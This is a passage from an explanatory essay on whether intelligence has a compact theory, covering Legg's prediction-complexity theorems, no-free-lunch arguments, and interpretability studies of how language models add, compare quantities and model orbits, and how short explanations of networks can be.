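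The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to turn inductive reasoning into a formal system. According to Sterkenburg, Putnam wanted a method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he showed that no method can do both. Solomonoff induction detects the patterns but is not computable.

Legg's contribution was to measure how complex the troublesome sequence is. A program can generate it by running the predictor and flipping each guess, and the flipping takes only a few extra instructions. Writing K for Kolmogorov complexity and c for a small constant,

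K(sequence) ≤ K(predictor) + c

Now suppose that a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. The sequence that defeats it must have complexity greater than n, because otherwise the predictor would have learned it. It follows that

K(predictor) > n − c

So a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must itself be about a million bits long. Legg concluded that "elegant and highly general constructive theories of prediction simply do not exist", where a constructive theory is one that specifies a working algorithm. The same conclusion applies to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will be rewarded.

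### What no formal system can prove

Some predictors are eventually right about every sequence of complexity up to n, and Legg described one. It is given the number of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever rather than stalling. It runs all the programs of up to n bits side by side, waits until that many have produced enough output, and predicts using one of those that matches the data so far.

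That number takes about n bits to write down and accounts for nearly all of the predictor's length. So the complexity in Legg's theorem need not resemble Minsky's thousands of principles. In this construction, it consists of a short procedure and one extremely informative number, which no general method can calculate.

Legg proved that, for large enough n, no consistent formal system can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, even though such predictors exist. Suppose the system did contain such a proof. A short program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one showing that some predictor learns all these sequences, and print that predictor. The program would need only a fixed amount of code and the value of n, which takes about 20 bits to write down when n is one million. The predictor would then have a description far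 shorter than n bits, which contradicts the earlier theorem. Legg estimated that, with reasonable choices of formal system and machine, this limit would begin at an n of around 1,000.

Legg went further than the theorem when he concluded from it that, past a certain level of complexity, mathematics cannot be used to discover powerful prediction algorithms, and that their development must become mainly experimental. The theorem rules out a proof that a program learns everything up to a given complexity, but people can still prove that a program learns everything in some narrower and more useful class. Legg's own paper contains such a proof.

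### How much do the hard sequences matter?

The proof concerns a single short predictor whose length stays fixed however complex the sequence is. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and keeps those whose output matches the data and continues for at least one more bit. It then puts these programs in a fixed order and predicts the next bit that the first one produced. Legg showed that this predictor eventually learns every sequence for which some program, even one a million bits long, takes fewer than 2^n steps to reach the nth bit for all sufficiently large n.

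This is a very loose speed limit. The program may take almost 2^120 steps to reach the 120th bit, which would take a machine running a billion billion steps per second about 42 billion years. A sequence can require long predictors only if every program that generates it keeps exceeding this limit. Legg accepted that such sequences are practically impossible to compute, and added that a far looser limit, such as 2^(2^n), would give the same result.

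This greatly weakens the theorem as an argument against a compact theory, because a method that learned everything except those sequences would be general enough for anybody. But Legg's short predictor is also useless in practice. After 50 bits, it must run about 2^51 programs for 2^51 steps each, which would take the same machine roughly 160,000 years for the next guess alone.

The original argument applies again if the predictor must be fast. Legg pointed out that the proof also works for measures of complexity that include computing time, as long as flipping a bit adds little complexity. If a predictor takes a second to make each guess, a computer can generate the sequence that defeats it at about one bit per second. So no fast predictor can learn every sequence that is fast to generate. But under these measures a predictor can be complex because it is long or because it is slow, and the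 theorem doesn't determine which. Legg's theorems also don't settle how short a fast predictor could be if it only had to learn the patterns that occur in practice, which matters more for AI.

They also apply only to the predictor's own program, not to what it learns. A short program that looks for repetition can learn a sequence that repeats the same million random bits forever. It then holds those bits in memory, but they came from the data, so the theorem doesn't cover them. In a neural network, the program corresponds roughly to the architecture and the learning rule, while most of what the network has learned is in its weights. Even a proof that a learning rule had to be long wouldn't show what the weights contain, and a short learning rule can fill them with information that can't be compressed.

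General intelligence also does not require the power Legg was asking for. Humans have general intelligence, but if a person's brain works in a computable way, there is a computable sequence that this person would predict wrongly at every step. People manage well enough because they rarely meet sequences constructed to defeat them.

Finally, a theory of intelligence can explain good predictors without being one, just as the theory of natural selection explains fit organisms without being one. Legg's paper is a short, precise account of how a predictor's power depends on the length of its program. Kosoy, who argued from Occam's razor that minds in general should have a simple theory, could accept Legg's account as part of that theory.

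### No free lunch

Other theorems reach a discouraging conclusion by simple counting. Suppose a forager knows whether each of nine kinds of mushroom is poisonous and has to guess about a tenth kind. Of the 1,024 ways to label ten kinds as poisonous or safe, only two agree with the nine known labels, one with the tenth kind poisonous and one with it safe. If every labelling is equally likely, no method of guessing can do better than a coin flip.

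David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 generalises this. Every learner's accuracy on examples it has not seen, averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems, is exactly 50%. A learner that does better than chance on some problems must therefore do worse than chance on others. Researchers call the assumptions that make a learner better at some problems its inductive bias.

Some researchers have used this to argue against the idea of general intelligence. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "general learning" has no meaning until somebody specifies which tasks are likely. Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), call universal generality a myth in practical terms. They expect an AI system that has to predict how proteins fold and also fold laundry to do worse at proteins than a specialist, unless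 it develops specialised parts of its own.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that the theorem averages over problems that hardly ever occur. Almost all possible datasets are noise. At most one in 512 bit strings has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself. Goldblum and colleagues prove their own version of the theorem, which shows that if the labels in a large dataset are random, then with high probability no classifier whose description is much shorter than the dataset can do appreciably better than chance on it, even on the examples it trained on.

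Real datasets are different, and the paper shows this by compressing them. As in minimum description length, the compressed length is the length of the network plus the length of the corrections needed to recover the labels from its predictions.

Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on tables of data and two standard collections of small images. For most of the tables and both image collections, the total was well below the size of the uncompressed labels. This would almost never happen with random labels.

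They also tested whether each field needs its own kind of learner. They took tables from fields such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a picture with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on the pictures. These networks are designed for photographs, in which neighbouring pixels usually belong together, but in the converted tables a pixel's position means nothing. The networks predicted well anyway, and a mathematical bound based on how far each network could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy. A preference for simple solutions seems to help in fields that have little else in common.

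A computer can search an enormous number of models for the one that does best on examples kept out of training, with little added risk of picking one that only looked good by luck. Goldblum and colleagues calculated that if it tried 100 million models on 20,000 such examples, the probability would be above 99 per cent that the winner's error rate on new examples of the same kind would be within 3.4 percentage points of its rate in the trial. This counts against the common inference from the no-free-lunch theorem that an expert must choose the right method for every problem.

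These results convincingly answer anyone who uses the theorem to argue that broad learners are impossible, but they don't explain why the next problem should resemble the earlier ones. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) applies the counting argument to whole problems as well as to single examples. If every sequence of problems is equally likely, solving a thousand problems doesn't help a learner with the next one. The paper makes the same point about evolution, using a population of creatures that each have a fixed response to every situation, with all possible sets of responses equally common. The creatures that survive three days of selection have all responded correctly three times, but on the fourth day they survive no more often than chance, so evolution can only build on a bias that the chemistry of early life already had.

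Ebtekar and colleagues also ask what Goldblum and colleagues mean by "low complexity", since simplicity depends on the language of description. They measure a program's length given everything the learner can already look up. By this measure, an enormous language model is simple for a computer with an internet connection, because a short command will download it. They prove that another predictor can do much better than Solomonoff induction based on this measure only if its code contains information about the data that the learner did not have, which no short program can create.

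This is an elegant answer to the problem of induction, but it helps less with finding a compact theory. It shortens a description partly by moving content into the background that the description assumes. For example, Goldblum and colleagues mention a nearly state-of-the-art vision model whose code is only 280 characters long but relies on PyTorch, a large software library. The theory of gravity, by contrast, is short even if we include the mathematics needed to state it.

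### Are real systems approximations to the ideal?

Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that the most capable AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. They cite evidence that networks prefer simple solutions, and experiments in which researchers trained networks to imitate Solomonoff induction using the output of random programs. If they are right, a few lines of mathematics already describe what these systems are approaching.

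Sterkenburg doubts that this description has much content. Any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction under some choice of programming language and limit on computing time. Every computable approximation also loses the one property that made the ideal special, its success on all computable patterns. So advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible. Sterkenburg thinks researchers would learn more by identifying the bias of each learning method and the kinds of data that suit it.

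Neth raises a related difficulty in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), which is that two defenses of Solomonoff induction conflict. Defenders answer the objection that nobody can run it by saying that people can approximate it. They also say that versions based on different languages agree in the long run, in reply to the charge that the choice of language is arbitrary. But the computable approximations need not agree in the long run, so defenders can't rely on both replies.

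I find no theorem here that excludes a compact theory of general intelligence.

The no-free-lunch theorems do restrict such a theory, though. It has to make some claim about the world as well as describe the learner, because the same learner would fail in a world of noise. That claim might be short, for instance that most patterns worth learning come from short, fast programs. It might instead be a long list of separate facts about language, physical objects and other people, each of which a learner has to exploit in a different way. In that case the sceptics would be right that no compact theory exists, although no theorem had shown it. Legg suggested restricting both the sequences and the predictors, and asking how quickly a predictor learns as well as whether it eventually succeeds. He expected this analysis to be much more difficult.

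## Do trained networks run algorithms or collections of heuristics?

Two teams studied how language models add, partly in the same models. One found a bag of heuristics, but the other found an algorithm that works by rotation. Later experiments suggest that both descriptions are largely true of the same neurons. On some other tasks, such as comparing lengths in different units, heuristics explain the models' answers better than any exact method does.

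### Finding the neurons that matter

Large language models are transformers, a type of network that splits text into tokens (words, numbers or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of activations for each one. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and blocks of neurons between them process each token separately. A neuron responds to some pattern in its input by raising or lowering the scores of possible next tokens, either directly or through later layers.

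Activation patching identifies the parts of a model that a task depends on. Suppose a model correctly completes "226 − 68 =" with 158. A researcher runs "21 + 17 =" through the model and records its activations, then runs the subtraction again, replacing one part's activations with those from the addition. If 158 becomes less likely and 38 more likely, that part influences the answer. Patching a neuron that tracks the answer without influencing it doesn't change the output.

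### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used patching to study how four language models, the largest with 70 billion weights, add, subtract, multiply and divide. In the circuit they found, a few attention heads copy information about the two numbers and the operator to the last token, the equals sign, and blocks of neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer there. To check that the circuit was sufficient, the team replaced all activations outside it with their averages over many problems. The circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where the intact model scores 1 and a model with every part averaged out scores 0.

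In Llama3-8B, the model the team studied most closely, only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, had to keep their real activations in the layers that produce the answer. Many of these neurons followed recognisable rules. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to features such as an even first number. The problem 226 − 68 fits both rules, since 226 is even and the result is 158.

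Together, coarse rules like these can pick out a single number. Suppose one neuron raises every number from 150 to 180, another raises numbers that end in 8, and a third raises numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 gets all three boosts, while 168 and 178 get two each.

The team wrote a program to sort neurons by the type of rule they matched, such as a range, a remainder or a digit pattern. The program counted a neuron as a heuristic if the problems that activated it overlapped enough with the problems the rule covered. By this standard, 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation were heuristics.

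Next, the team switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on the problems covered by that type's rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent, and fell less on other problems. The partial drop makes sense if each answer depends on several rules and the model can partly do without any one of them. Switching off neurons from all the types that applied to a problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number from types that didn't apply.

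Problems that the model got wrong had more applicable neurons, on average, than problems it got right, so a shortage of rules did not cause the errors. But the combined push of those neurons toward the correct answer was slightly weaker. Heuristics were already the main source of correct answers in the earliest published training snapshot of Pythia-6.9B that was good at arithmetic, so they had not replaced an earlier algorithm.

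Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the categories by eye, and that the tested models read a number such as 226 as one token, which makes it hard for them to work digit by digit as children do. Listing what each neuron responds to also doesn't show whether a single procedure connects the neurons. A much smaller network provides an example of such a procedure.

### From a table to a few rotations

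Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap round to 0 after 112, as hours do on a clock, so 112 + 3 = 2. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised these but still did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through its training examples, it became almost perfect on the rest too.

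By then it was adding by rotation. On an ordinary clock, 8 hours is a turn of 240 degrees and 6 hours is a turn of 180. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn and 60 degrees more, so the hand points to 2. The network represents each number a by the position of a clock hand, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the angle for one step. A standard identity gives the horizontal position after both turns:

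cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar identity gives the vertical position. The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when turning back by c returns the hand to its starting point.

The network uses five dials with steps larger than 1/113 of a turn, such as 14/113 on one and 52/113 on another, and adds their scores. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2. With steps of 1/113 of a turn, neighbouring answers would be about 3 degrees apart and would score almost the same.

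Several tests support this account. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using the sines and cosines of a single dial explained most of the activity, and the network was just as accurate when the team replaced those neurons with their formulas. Keeping only the five dials' contribution to the output reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output had been making predictions slightly worse.

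The dials began to form after about 1,400 passes, long before the network improved on unseen sums. The training procedure penalised large weights, and this penalty gradually removed the memorised answers once the dials could compute the sums. The networks did not get beyond memorisation without this penalty or something similar.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as a move from rote memorisation to principled understanding. The contents of this trained network do have a compact theory, since a few rotations replace a table of 12,769 entries. But the task was tiny and had an exact rule to find, and Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use more and bigger circuits on much harder tasks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that even for modular addition, different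 training settings can produce different mechanisms.

### The Clock in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for similar dials in three language models trained on ordinary text. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98 per cent. Nikankin's team also found heuristics in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, among other models.

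In all three models, the activations for a number placed it on a straight line and on four dials, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so the paper calls the whole arrangement a generalised helix. To add 37 and 48, the model turns each dial by both amounts, a procedure known as the Clock:

| Number | Dial of 2 | Dial of 5 | Dial of 10 | Dial of 100 |
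|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 37 |
| 48 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 48 |
| 85 (the sum) | 1 | 0 | 5 | 85 |

The dial of 10 gives the last digit, and the dial of 100 gives the rough position. All four dials read the same for 85 and 185, but their positions on the line differ. A model could in principle add using the line alone, but Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the line is too noisy and that the dials make the answer more precise.

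They traced the steps in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine these helices into one for the sum, and later layers convert that into an answer. They tested this by replacing the model's real activations with a helix computed from their formula. The formula uses nine numbers, but at some layers it restored the correct answer better than a general statistical summary that uses 27.

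They could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one, though they suspect that it uses the same identities as the small network. They also acknowledge that the Clock may be one method among several. The evidence for the Clock was weaker in Llama3.1-8B, which was by far the most accurate of the three models.

### One mechanism at two levels

The two accounts are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. A neuron that is active for every even result follows a remainder heuristic, but it also reads the dial of 2. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such periodic features, but say they are only part of a mechanism with many other heuristics. Column addition also relies on memorised facts, such as 7 + 8 = 15, but it is an algorithm because it combines them in a way that works for numbers of any length. So a network whose individual neurons follow narrow rules may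 still run an algorithm at a higher level.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the two levels fit together. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though its activations arrange the months in a circle, so it might have found the answer by moving six places round that circle.

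The team confirmed this by patching activations in both directions. Activations from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer February to a question about months, and activations from the question about August made it answer 14 to an unrelated sum. Sometimes it answered 114, which is consistent with all the dials repeating after 100.

Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2 per cent of one layer, compute these sums. They form separate clusters, one for each dial, and the model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. Each neuron responds to a simple numerical pattern and could be called a heuristic on its own, but unrelated heuristics would be unlikely to form clusters that each add on one dial, or to work unchanged on calendar questions.

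The rest of the calculation is less reliable. The model answered 82 per cent of the month questions correctly when the interval was a year or less, and most of its mistakes came when the answer ran past December. For longer intervals, such as twenty months after October, it often computed the right total, 30, but failed to convert it to June. Patching recovered the correct total in 63 per cent of trials on questions the model had answered wrongly. So the model seems to have a general method of adding, followed by a much less consistent method of converting totals into months.

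The Clock also leaves a good deal of ordinary addition unexplained. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's most important neurons with formulas based on the dials, they recovered about 75 per cent of the real neurons' performance. Their helix also did worse than a general statistical summary when dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5. Feucht and colleagues had to make the dials ten times stronger than normal to steer the model's answers, which suggests that later layers also use other information.

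The Clock is a shorter description than a list of thousands of heuristics, but it needs sizeable corrections. It seems the better account of how these models add, though other rules also contribute to the answer. These experiments give much less reason to expect an equally simple account of multiplication or division.

### The same problem in symbols, words and code

Llama-3-8B's accuracy at multiplication depends on how the problem is written, whereas the accuracy of a general method should not. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that the model got 75 per cent of a set of multiplications right when they were written in symbols, 97 per cent as Python code and 65 per cent as word problems. They wanted to know whether it used different neurons for each format.

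The most important neurons were largely the same across the three formats, both in this model and in two smaller ones. Switching off these shared neurons badly damaged arithmetic in all three formats, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. The team also took problems that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the correct run into the incorrect one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions and over 80 per cent of the failed multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

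Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The transfer experiment is weaker evidence for this than the percentages make it seem. The team copied activations from the layers where the answer emerges, so they may have copied an answer the model had already computed in a successful run. The experiment shows that the formats share a code for answers, but not that the model computes them the same way each time.

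The heuristic labels were less stable than the neurons. On average, only 30.6 per cent of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same families of heuristics in all three formats, though partial overlap was much higher. If the labels described precisely what each neuron does, they should have changed less. They may be rough descriptions of neurons that are easier to understand as a group.

### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

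The case for heuristics is stronger when models have to compare quantities. To compare 1.2 metres with 110 centimetres, an exact method would first convert 1.2 metres to 120 centimetres. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on lengths and weights. The results fit a cruder method that combines two separate cues, the size of the number and the size of the unit. In this example, the larger number favours 110 centimetres and the larger unit favours 1.2 metres.

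The models were accurate when the quantities were far apart and much worse when they were close. An exact method with imprecise measurements would also struggle with close comparisons, so this alone is only weak evidence that the models use heuristics. Stronger evidence comes from one model's close comparisons of metric lengths. The true difference in length explained only 2 per cent of the variation in how strongly the model preferred one answer, while two simple cues, which number was bigger and which unit was bigger, explained 76 per cent. Changing the activations that represent these cues also shifted the model's answers more reliably than changing those that represent the two converted lengths.

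Sasaki and colleagues caution that their methods don't rule out exact computation, which may coexist with heuristics in the same model. They also looked at a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. It often wrote out correct conversions, sometimes in both directions, but could still settle an easy comparison by stating that one quantity was clearly larger. A model may therefore carry out an exact procedure in writing even if it uses heuristics when it has to answer immediately.

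### Othello and planetary orbits

Networks might learn compact rules outside arithmetic too. One that predicts moves in a game might learn to track the board, and one that predicts orbits might learn the law of gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving trained networks small new tasks and seeing how they generalised.

For the board game Othello, they trained five types of network on 20 million games, written only as lists of moves. The networks' top predictions were legal at least about 90 per cent of the time. They then gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and retrained the networks on 100 examples at a time. A network that relies on board positions should give the same label to different move lists that lead to the same position, and should not systematically confuse different positions.

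On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no training on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84. All five types of network became worse at telling boards apart after training on the game.

This seems to be because the networks grouped together boards that allow the same moves. When the team retrained one network to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but its incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The network had been trained to predict moves, which did not require knowing the whole board.

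In the orbit experiment, researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary motion. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then retrained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for the equation that best matched its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search instead found a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. One law was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance.

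This is strong evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it had no compact theory. A planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so representing that mass would have done little to improve the network's predictions on the original data. However, a second experiment, with two bodies of similar mass, also produced a nonsensical law. Predicting an orbit also doesn't require calculating a force. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. Finally, Vafa's team tested how the networks behaved after retraining, so their results do not directly show what the networks calculated internally.

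Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins were no more related than any other two tokens, and the network never accurately learned which bins were close together. It could therefore hardly have learned a law that depends on distance.

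Liu's team gave a transformer continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The transformer then learned to fit ellipses to the planets' paths, as Kepler had. When the researchers also limited it to the most recent positions, it represented Newtonian forces. With Newton's law, the last two positions are enough to determine the next one, while an ellipse is easier to fit to a longer history. So the same kind of network can learn a patchwork of heuristics, Kepler's geometry or Newton's forces, depending on fairly simple choices about its inputs. But Liu's team knew which theory they were looking for, and nobody knows which choices would lead a language model to an equally compact theory of all the subjects in its training text.

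### What strong performance shows

These networks are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The largest, Llama3-70B, dates from 2024, and the largest in the 2026 experiments has 32 billion weights. Sasaki's team found the same pattern of errors in models with 4 to 32 billion weights, so there is no sign that size alone replaces heuristics with exact methods in that range. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms. Outside researchers generally cannot repeat these experiments on the most capable systems because the developers keep the weights private.

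Those systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This doesn't establish that they reason from general principles, because a valid proof doesn't show how the system found it. One system might use thousands of heuristics to suggest steps, discard the steps that fail and keep going until a complete argument passes every check. Another might find the same proof by following a compact search method.

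Performance does rule out some mechanisms. There are about 10^40 pairs of twenty-digit numbers, so a network that reliably adds random pairs cannot be looking up the answers in a table. It could still use heuristics to add single digits, writing down each digit and carry as it goes. The general procedure would then be in the sequence of written steps, and the calculation behind each step could be as messy as Minsky expected.

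A network's mistakes often reveal more about how it works than its correct answers do. The answer of 114 pointed to dials that repeat after 100, and the errors on close comparisons pointed to separate cues for numbers and units. As systems make fewer mistakes, researchers will have less of this evidence and will depend more on experiments inside the network.

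## How short can an explanation of a whole network be?

Someone who understood every neuron in a language model's addition circuit would understand only a tiny part of what the model does, and would still know almost nothing about how it translates a letter or debugs a program. Sceptics who call trained networks an irreducible tangle mean the whole network. Researchers can test this claim by asking how much of a network's performance the best explanation of a given length accounts for.

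Large language models lie somewhere between two extremes. One is a network that has memorised a random telephone directory. An explanation a tenth as long as the directory can account for about a tenth of the names, and each further name lengthens the explanation by the same amount. The other is the small network that adds using five dials, where a page of trigonometry accounts for almost everything the network does.

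### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off for some very small networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They reasoned that understanding a network should make it easier to prove that the network is accurate. A person who knows how it works can skip most of the possible inputs, instead of having to run the network on all of them.

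The team trained 151 transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and no blocks of neurons, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and the network copies the number with the most weight. For the input 9, 12, 10, 11, about 70 per cent of the weight falls on 12, so the network outputs 12.

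Each proof is mainly a calculation on the network's weights that gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The length of the proof is the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

| Method of proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million possible inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
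| Also assume the worst about all the much smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The three-number shortcut works because the head's output is a weighted average of each number's contribution. For example, if the network is right about the simpler inputs 41, 7, 7, 12 and 41, 23, 23, 12, it must also be right about 41, 7, 23, 12. The shortcut makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

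The last method saves much less and weakens the proof's guarantee much more. It relies on the fact that the head attends more to larger numbers, almost regardless of the rest of the input. The proof can therefore group all the numbers well below the largest and assume that the most harmful of them is present. If the network might fail under that assumption, the proof counts the input as a failure, even if the network actually gets it right.

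Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers each proof leaves unexplained, meaning how many someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour in full. Running every input leaves about a billion, because the network gives 64 scores per input. The best of the shorter proofs leave about 4,000, but the whole network has only about 8,300 weights. So although "find the largest number and copy it" is a very short explanation of the algorithm, the corrections needed to recover this particular network from it are still about half as long as the network.

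### Errors without a pattern

The shorter proofs give weak guarantees mainly because of small errors that nobody can explain. The matrix that determines the head's preferences has one dominant pattern, about 600 times stronger than the next, and the rest looks like noise. This matrix is a product of several others, each of which also consists of a main pattern and apparent noise. When the team simplified each one separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed essentially nothing.

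Suppose an answer depends on the sum of 100 small errors, each either +1 or −1. If the signs are unrelated, most of the errors cancel and the total is usually about 10 in either direction. A proof that contains no information about the signs has to allow for 100, which is 10 times too large. If this happens at four successive steps, the allowance can become 10,000 times too large.

Gross and colleagues call these errors structureless, and speculate that there is often no short explanation of why they fail to build up in a real network. That would make compact proofs difficult for large models, which have many layers. It is less of a problem for compact theories, because a theory does not have to prove what happens in the worst case. The physics of gases predicts the pressure in a room well, yet nobody could use it to prove that the molecules will never all gather in one corner. The guarantee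 of 70 per cent also understates how good the team's explanation of its own networks was. The explanation treats the order of the numbers as irrelevant, and when the researchers deleted the part of the head's calculation that depends on order, accuracy stayed at 99.9 per cent. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

Despite this strictness, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to score an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. Later work on networks that learn group operations, such as modular addition, found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length. But people had to design a new proof by hand for each network and task, which isn't feasible for a model that does millions of things.

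### What sparse autoencoders leave out

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to generate such proofs automatically, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because single neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that converts the activations at one point in a model into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. It is trained both to rebuild the activations accurately from these features and to keep few of them nonzero. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, such as passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. The labels explain none of the reconstruction error, which is the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

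In 2024, OpenAI researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions of them. The autoencoder had 16 million features, but the error in its reconstructions still reduced GPT-4's performance to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features for many layers. The 2026 team trained one on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes simple stories. They replaced the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions and scored how well the model worked, from 0 (as badly as with no activations) to 1 (as well as with the real ones). The score was above 0.9 in the first layer and 0.13 in the last. The automatic proofs gave meaningful guarantees for parts of single layers but none for the whole model. The crosscoder also had about 40 million weights, which is hardly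 a compact description of such a small model.

Some of the mess came from the crosscoder itself. In an ordinary crosscoder, several features usually act on the same neuron at once, and the strongest accounts for only 30 per cent of their total effect on average. When the team penalised this overlap during training, the share rose to 60 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature for each neuron then preserved 63 per cent of the crosscoder's performance, compared with 10 per cent before. A stronger penalty made the reconstruction less accurate, so the team could not remove all the overlap without losing accuracy.

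Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the features found by sparse autoencoders and similar tools stay the same when a sentence is reworded. In their example, a sentence about growing a pathogen activates features for microbial culture, but when one word is replaced with a synonym, the strongest features are about workplace culture. For GPT-2's autoencoder, changing one word preserved only about 11 of the 20 strongest features in an average layer, and rephrasing the whole sentence preserved about 5. Newer models did better when only one word changed. The instability comes partly from the models themselves, since a one-word change also altered GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21 per cent of cases.

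The gap between the autoencoder and the real activations grew in later layers, as it did with the crosscoder. But when Ladner and Althoff retrained GPT-2's autoencoder at one layer to handle reworded text, their upper bound on the gap fell by about 90 per cent, and the autoencoder used far fewer features at a time. A large error in today's autoencoders is therefore poor evidence that better ones will have the same error.

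Anthropic's circuit tracing also follows how features affect one another. Its researchers replace the model's blocks of neurons with networks similar to sparse autoencoders, add back the reconstruction error for the prompt they are studying, and trace which features led to the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that this gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A higher success rate would not by itself make the explanation compact. A method that produces a new diagram for every prompt resembles a proof that runs the model on every input, unless the same few pieces recur across diagrams.

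### Are the neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field was wrong to give up on neurons. He had helped find one of the best-known confusing neurons, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks that he and others misread such cases, and that many neurons have one main role from which related ones grow. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, he estimated that only 2 to 4 per cent of neurons' roles were not yet understood.

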